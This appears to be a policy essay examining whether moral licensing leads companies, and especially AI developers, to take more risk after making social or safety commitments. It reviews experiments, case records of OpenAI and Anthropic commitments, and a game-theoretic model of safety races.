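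In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues tried to trace, step by step, how a company's record affects its managers' decisions. They proposed that when a company beats its social targets, its managers think better of the company, then of themselves, and then relax. In data that included 7,412 observations of companies, those that had outperformed their own past and their peers later did less good and more harm, while those that had underperformed improved. Perkins and colleagues' supplementary document reports a similar pattern with a separate measure of companies' reputational risk.

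However, chance would also produce this pattern. An unusually good score often includes some luck and tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one. Using another rating doesn't remove this problem, because it can return to normal in the same way.

The experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive good or bad news. In one, 415 participants played a chief executive. Those who learned that their company had outperformed chose more pollution than those who received no feedback (43.5 against 35.8), which is licensing, but the two groups gave about the same amount to charity. In five later experiments, including replications, the harmful option was a cheaper supplier with questionable practices, and none showed licensing on that choice. In the last, with 287 participants, people led to feel highly moral were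 less inclined towards the harmful option than people led to feel less moral (32.6 against 42.7). This suggests consistency, but there was no neutral group, so the difference could reflect either kind of feedback. A more common result was that people who received bad news about their company, or about their own morality, spent more on good causes.

Bouwman and Indriawan studied 239 chief executives of American companies who won awards from organisations such as *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Ernst & Young between 2005 and 2022. They estimated the cost of each company's air pollution and compared the winners' companies with others before and after the award. They estimated that pollution increased by about 14 percent using one method and about 53 percent using another. The increase was larger when more of the executive's pay depended on the share price.

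But the awards were for business success, and none was specifically for sustainability. Bouwman and Indriawan argue that success earns a leader similar freedom, which extends moral licensing well beyond its usual meaning. Overconfidence after an award, or pressure to keep the share price rising, could explain the result without moral licensing.

List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, ran a field experiment on workers' conduct rather than their employer's. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the money without finishing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. In the 2017 working paper, which covers more than 3,000 workers, 20 percent more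 workers cheated when the employer mentioned its good works. The 2021 published version covers more than 1,500 workers and puts the increase at 24 percent.

The way the employer described the donation made a large difference. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports a 30 percent rise in the number of cheaters when the employer said the donation was made on behalf of the workers. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the effect in the working paper was statistically significant only with that phrase. This fits the licensing explanation, since the phrase gives workers a share of the good deed, but few companies describe their donations that way. In another part of the experiment, cheating rose by 53 percent when 29 percent of the wage was donated instead, but those workers were also paid less,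 which is itself a reason to cheat.

Burbano and Chiles ran a similar experiment and found the opposite. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could compare the calls workers reported with the calls they received. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, and those who signed an honour code misreported 0.54 fewer. Neither stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned. In an accompanying survey of about 200 full-time employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good. Workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more, as licensing would predict, but volunteers may differ from other workers in other ways.

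Both experiments used temporary online workers, and List acknowledged in Mic's *Why employees at do-gooder CSR companies may be more likely to cheat* that full-time staff at a socially responsible company may differ. The experiments also concern people cheating an employer, whereas executives who rush a release put others at risk. The closest parallel in an AI company would be an engineer who skimps on assigned safety tests because the company already does so much for safety. Checking the engineer's work is an obvious remedy, but it may weaken the engineer's sense of sharing the company's values. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found that telling workers about the employer's values made them feel they shared those values, but only when the employer was not also monitoring them.

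## The argument that safety commitments license risky AI deployment

The more serious worry concerns executives, who might be readier to release a dangerous model because they have promised to be careful. No known author argues this in full. Reconstructed from the psychology, the argument needs four premises:

1. Making a safety commitment gives the people who make it moral credit, either as a balance to spend or as a record that makes later conduct look innocent.
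2. This credit makes them less restrained afterwards.
3. The people who decide whether to release a model made the commitment, or share the credit for it.
4. The lost restraint outweighs whatever restraint the commitment itself adds.

A LessWrong comment about the leading AI companies seems to come closest to this argument. The commenter thinks that most staff are sincere, but that their stories about themselves change to justify whatever their company does, and that people who can't adjust leave. This resembles moral credentials. But the commenter also thinks the companies would take the same risks without any safety work, in which case their commitments don't make anything worse.

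Another LessWrong user names moral licensing as a danger of a proposal that AI company employees offset the harm of their jobs by donating to safety causes. This would be very like moral accounting, but it involves a personal donation rather than a company's promise. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its risks. Attachment to the work could cause this even if nobody felt they had earned an exception.

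### Testing the premises

In the experiments, people earn moral credit with very little effort. Publishing a safety policy takes far more effort and happens in public, where the evidence for licensing is strongest. But the participants had finished their good deed, whereas a company that promises to test its models has not yet tested anything. If Merritt and colleagues are right that people behave more consistently when they see a good deed as a sign of commitment, people who make a promise should usually keep it.

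A vague commitment may be more likely to license a rushed release than a precise one, because moral credentials help only when conduct is ambiguous. An executive who promised "thorough" testing can tell herself and others that two weeks was thorough, which she couldn't do if she had promised eight weeks. A precise commitment could still license lapses in areas it doesn't cover. Another difficulty for the argument is that most experiments measure the second act within minutes of the first, while a company may release a model years after making its promise.

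The third premise is most plausible when the chief executive both announces the policy and approves the release. Otherwise it depends mainly on Kouchaki's shaky evidence that moral credit passes between colleagues.

Even if all of this holds, the commitment might still do more good than harm. Suppose executives would approve 30 percent of borderline releases without a safety commitment. A licensing effect of d = 0.15, the size in *Many Labs 3*, would raise that to about 35 percent, and the commitment would have to stop about 15 percent of the approved releases to break even. The 0.51 that Rotella and colleagues estimate for observed good deeds would raise approvals to about 49 percent, and the commitment would have to stop about 40 percent of them. These figures assume that executives' willingness follows a bell curve and that laboratory effects carry over to them, which nobody has shown.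 Still, they suggest that if licensing is as weak as the largest replication found, a commitment needs to stop only a modest share of the releases executives would otherwise approve to be worth having.

Safety commitments constrain a company partly because employees can quote them in meetings and journalists can check whether the company kept them. Nobody has measured how many risky releases this pressure prevents.

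It is easier to find out what companies did after making commitments, but their conduct is weak evidence about licensing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on indicators drawn from their 2023 promises, such as whether a company reported the adversarial testing it used to judge a model fit for release. The scores show which promises companies kept, but they can't show licensing, because a company can break a promise and still behave better than it would have without making one.

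### OpenAI's compute for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who would lead the team, announced it in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which committed the company to devoting 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem, over a period of four years. Compute means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.

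Ten months later both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, puts the team's actual share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. That figure isn't directly comparable with the promise, which was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of its later total.

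The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get equal amounts of compute each year or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it did not clearly reserve the full 20% for this team. Moral credentials depend on this sort of ambiguity, which would have let an executive refuse a request for chips and still believe that the company would eventually keep its word.

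OpenAI gave Kahn no explanation. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained internally, chief technology officer Mira Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. After he resigned and criticised the company publicly, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman posted a reply, reproduced in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. The reply doesn't mention the 20 percent commitment. It begins with OpenAI's earlier good deeds: raising awareness of the risks, calling for international governance "before such calls were popular", and working to release GPT-4 safely.

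This is the clearest case in the four records of a company answering criticism by citing its past good conduct. But Altman and Brockman wrote it for the public after the event, so it is much better evidence of what they expected to reassure people than of why anyone refused the chips.

The rest of the record doesn't fit licensing well. If the commitment was never realistic, the people who approved it may not have expected to keep it, which is closer to safety-washing or carelessness. Leike told the New Yorker that the commitment had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The executives whom Kahn links to the refusals, Murati and research vice-president Bob McGrew, did not write the announcement, though they may have shared the credit for it. Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence, while another said the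 team had lacked compute from the beginning. Licensing also requires that OpenAI would have given the team more compute if it had promised nothing, which is hard to believe.

A different OpenAI promise is a closer parallel to risky deployment. In 2023 the company promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models. The Sun Journal reported that the following spring, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry a new testing procedure so that GPT-4o could launch in May. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. This suggests that managers had treated the date as settled, but a company that had made no promise to the White House could have done the same.

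### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

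Anthropic's stated reason was the competition explanation: if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also credited the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies. But it presented this as a review of what had worked, and did not argue that it had earned the right to promise less.

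Licensing through credentials could still have played a part. People who have spent years at the company with the strongest reputation for safety may easily see a weaker promise as the responsible choice. But someone without that reputation might also find the argument about competitors persuasive, and the argument might even be correct.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took a harsher view, in effect accusing Anthropic of safety-washing by saying it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Khlaaf also objected that Anthropic's policies had from the start concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from current chatbots, which criminals had used for fraud. If that is right, the policy left a large area in which executives could feel responsible without having promised anything. Khlaaf's criticism doesn't show whether the policy made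 them less careful there.

Anthropic's conduct after the rewrite is mixed evidence for licensing. That spring it announced a model called Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public as too dangerous, mainly because of its hacking abilities. Two months later, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. Holding back the first model could have made it easier to release the second. But the guardrails are an obvious alternative explanation, and if they work well, the release may not have been a lapse.

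### The White House Joint Commitment

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce these commitments.

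OpenAI, one of the signatories, lists its next steps on its *Safety* news page. On November 5 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, which it presented as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". Four days later it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

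OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model in a dangerous field, about five weeks after signing, and announced the outside assessments 11 days later. A critic could call this licensing, but the dates also fit a supporter's view that OpenAI was being consistent, since it started doing something it had promised. Showing licensing would require evidence that OpenAI checked the model less carefully than it would have without signing.

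Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing months before a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which led to a lawsuit against the company. The Joint Commitment can't have licensed that push, because the push came first. This makes a causal link even harder to establish.

It was President Trump who cited the developers' past good conduct. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" so far and called the agreement "morally binding", while continuing to oppose federal legislation. This looks more like an outsider giving the developers a licence than executives licensing themselves.

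### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Here a company with many safety commitments chose more restraint, whereas the licensing argument predicts less, and there was no lapse for its past conduct to excuse.

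One such decision can't refute a general tendency. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A highly visible sacrifice that does little for safety should worry anyone who believes in licensing, because whoever makes it may get more credit than it deserves. But the delay could still be expensive for Anthropic, and Gneezy and colleagues found that costly good acts led to consistency. It is also too early to know what Anthropic will do when training starts in January.

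OpenAI has also made sacrifices for safety. In August 2026 it paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause then. If a good reputation for safety breeds complacency, one would expect roughly this pattern, with the more criticised company taking more trouble. But the two companies may have faced different problems that month.

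### Commitments backed by sanctions

Commitments can fail without any licensing, because a company that keeps its word may lose to one that doesn't. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model this mathematically as a race between two developers for a large prize. In every round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. A developer that wins by skipping them has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

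Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast but carries a disaster risk of p. When the prize is much larger than the other costs and income, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers copy whichever strategy does better, and they settle on safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between those values is a dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all were safe but most end up unsafe. If s is 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from 33 to 78 percent.

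Suppose the risk is 50 percent and winning the whole prize at the safe pace is worth 1. Two safe developers share the prize and average 0.5 each. If one skips precautions, it averages 0.75 (half of 1.5) and the other gets nothing. If both skip them, each averages 0.375. Each developer therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did.

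Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and if one breaks it, either the rival or an outside institution can slow the violator. A rival that punishes also loses some speed. In a population of 100 developers who copied one another's successes, this arrangement led to less unsafe development in the dilemma zone than punishment without agreements. The most successful strategy in much of the zone was to be safe with partners who committed, punish any who cheated, and take risks against those who refused to commit, so refusing brought no advantage. When punishing slowed the punisher a lot, some developers who promised safety and then cheated survived.

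None of the four company records involved an arrangement like this. OpenAI's compute promise and the Joint Commitment carried no announced penalty. Anthropic's original policy bound only Anthropic, and the company's reason for changing it resembles the position of the safe developer who gets nothing while an unsafe rival wins.

A serious weakness of the model as a guide to policy is that the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but no one else is harmed. With the numbers above, skipping precautions is therefore better for society in the model whenever the risk of disaster is below a third. Counting harm to the public would make safety worthwhile at much lower risks. It would also strengthen the case for binding companies that refuse to commit, which Han and colleagues leave unpunished. The developers in the model also have no self-image, so it can't show whether licensing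 would undo the benefit. If licensing made cheating more tempting, the penalties would have to be larger.

### Audits and legal duties

If licensing is not real, audits and legal duties are still useful. An auditor can catch a company that never intended to keep its promise, and a legal duty on every developer puts a careful one at less of a competitive disadvantage. There would be no psychological reason to discourage voluntary commitments, and even a weak commitment would give employees and journalists a standard to hold the company to. Leike, for example, could complain about a specific shortfall because OpenAI had published a number.

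If licensing is real, the same measures should be designed differently. Saunders recommends that people without a conflict of interest take part in high-stakes decisions. Licensing would be a reason to also bar whoever gets public credit for a safety policy from approving exceptions to it. Commitments should also state amounts, dates and methods of calculation, since a vague promise leaves more room for an innocent interpretation. Governments and journalists should withhold praise until a company has finished the tests.

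Passing an audit could also license risk-taking, because it too is a good deed. A company that receives a general certificate of good practice might relax until the next inspection, so auditors should examine and report on each major release separately. They should also check work that the company's policy doesn't mention, where executives might otherwise feel entitled to take risks.

The two views differ most on promises that nobody enforces. If licensing were strong enough to outweigh the pressure a promise creates, an agreement like the Joint Commitment could be worse than none, and a government that couldn't add penalties should not ask for such an agreement. If licensing is weak or absent, the main danger is that the government accepts the promise as a substitute for a law.
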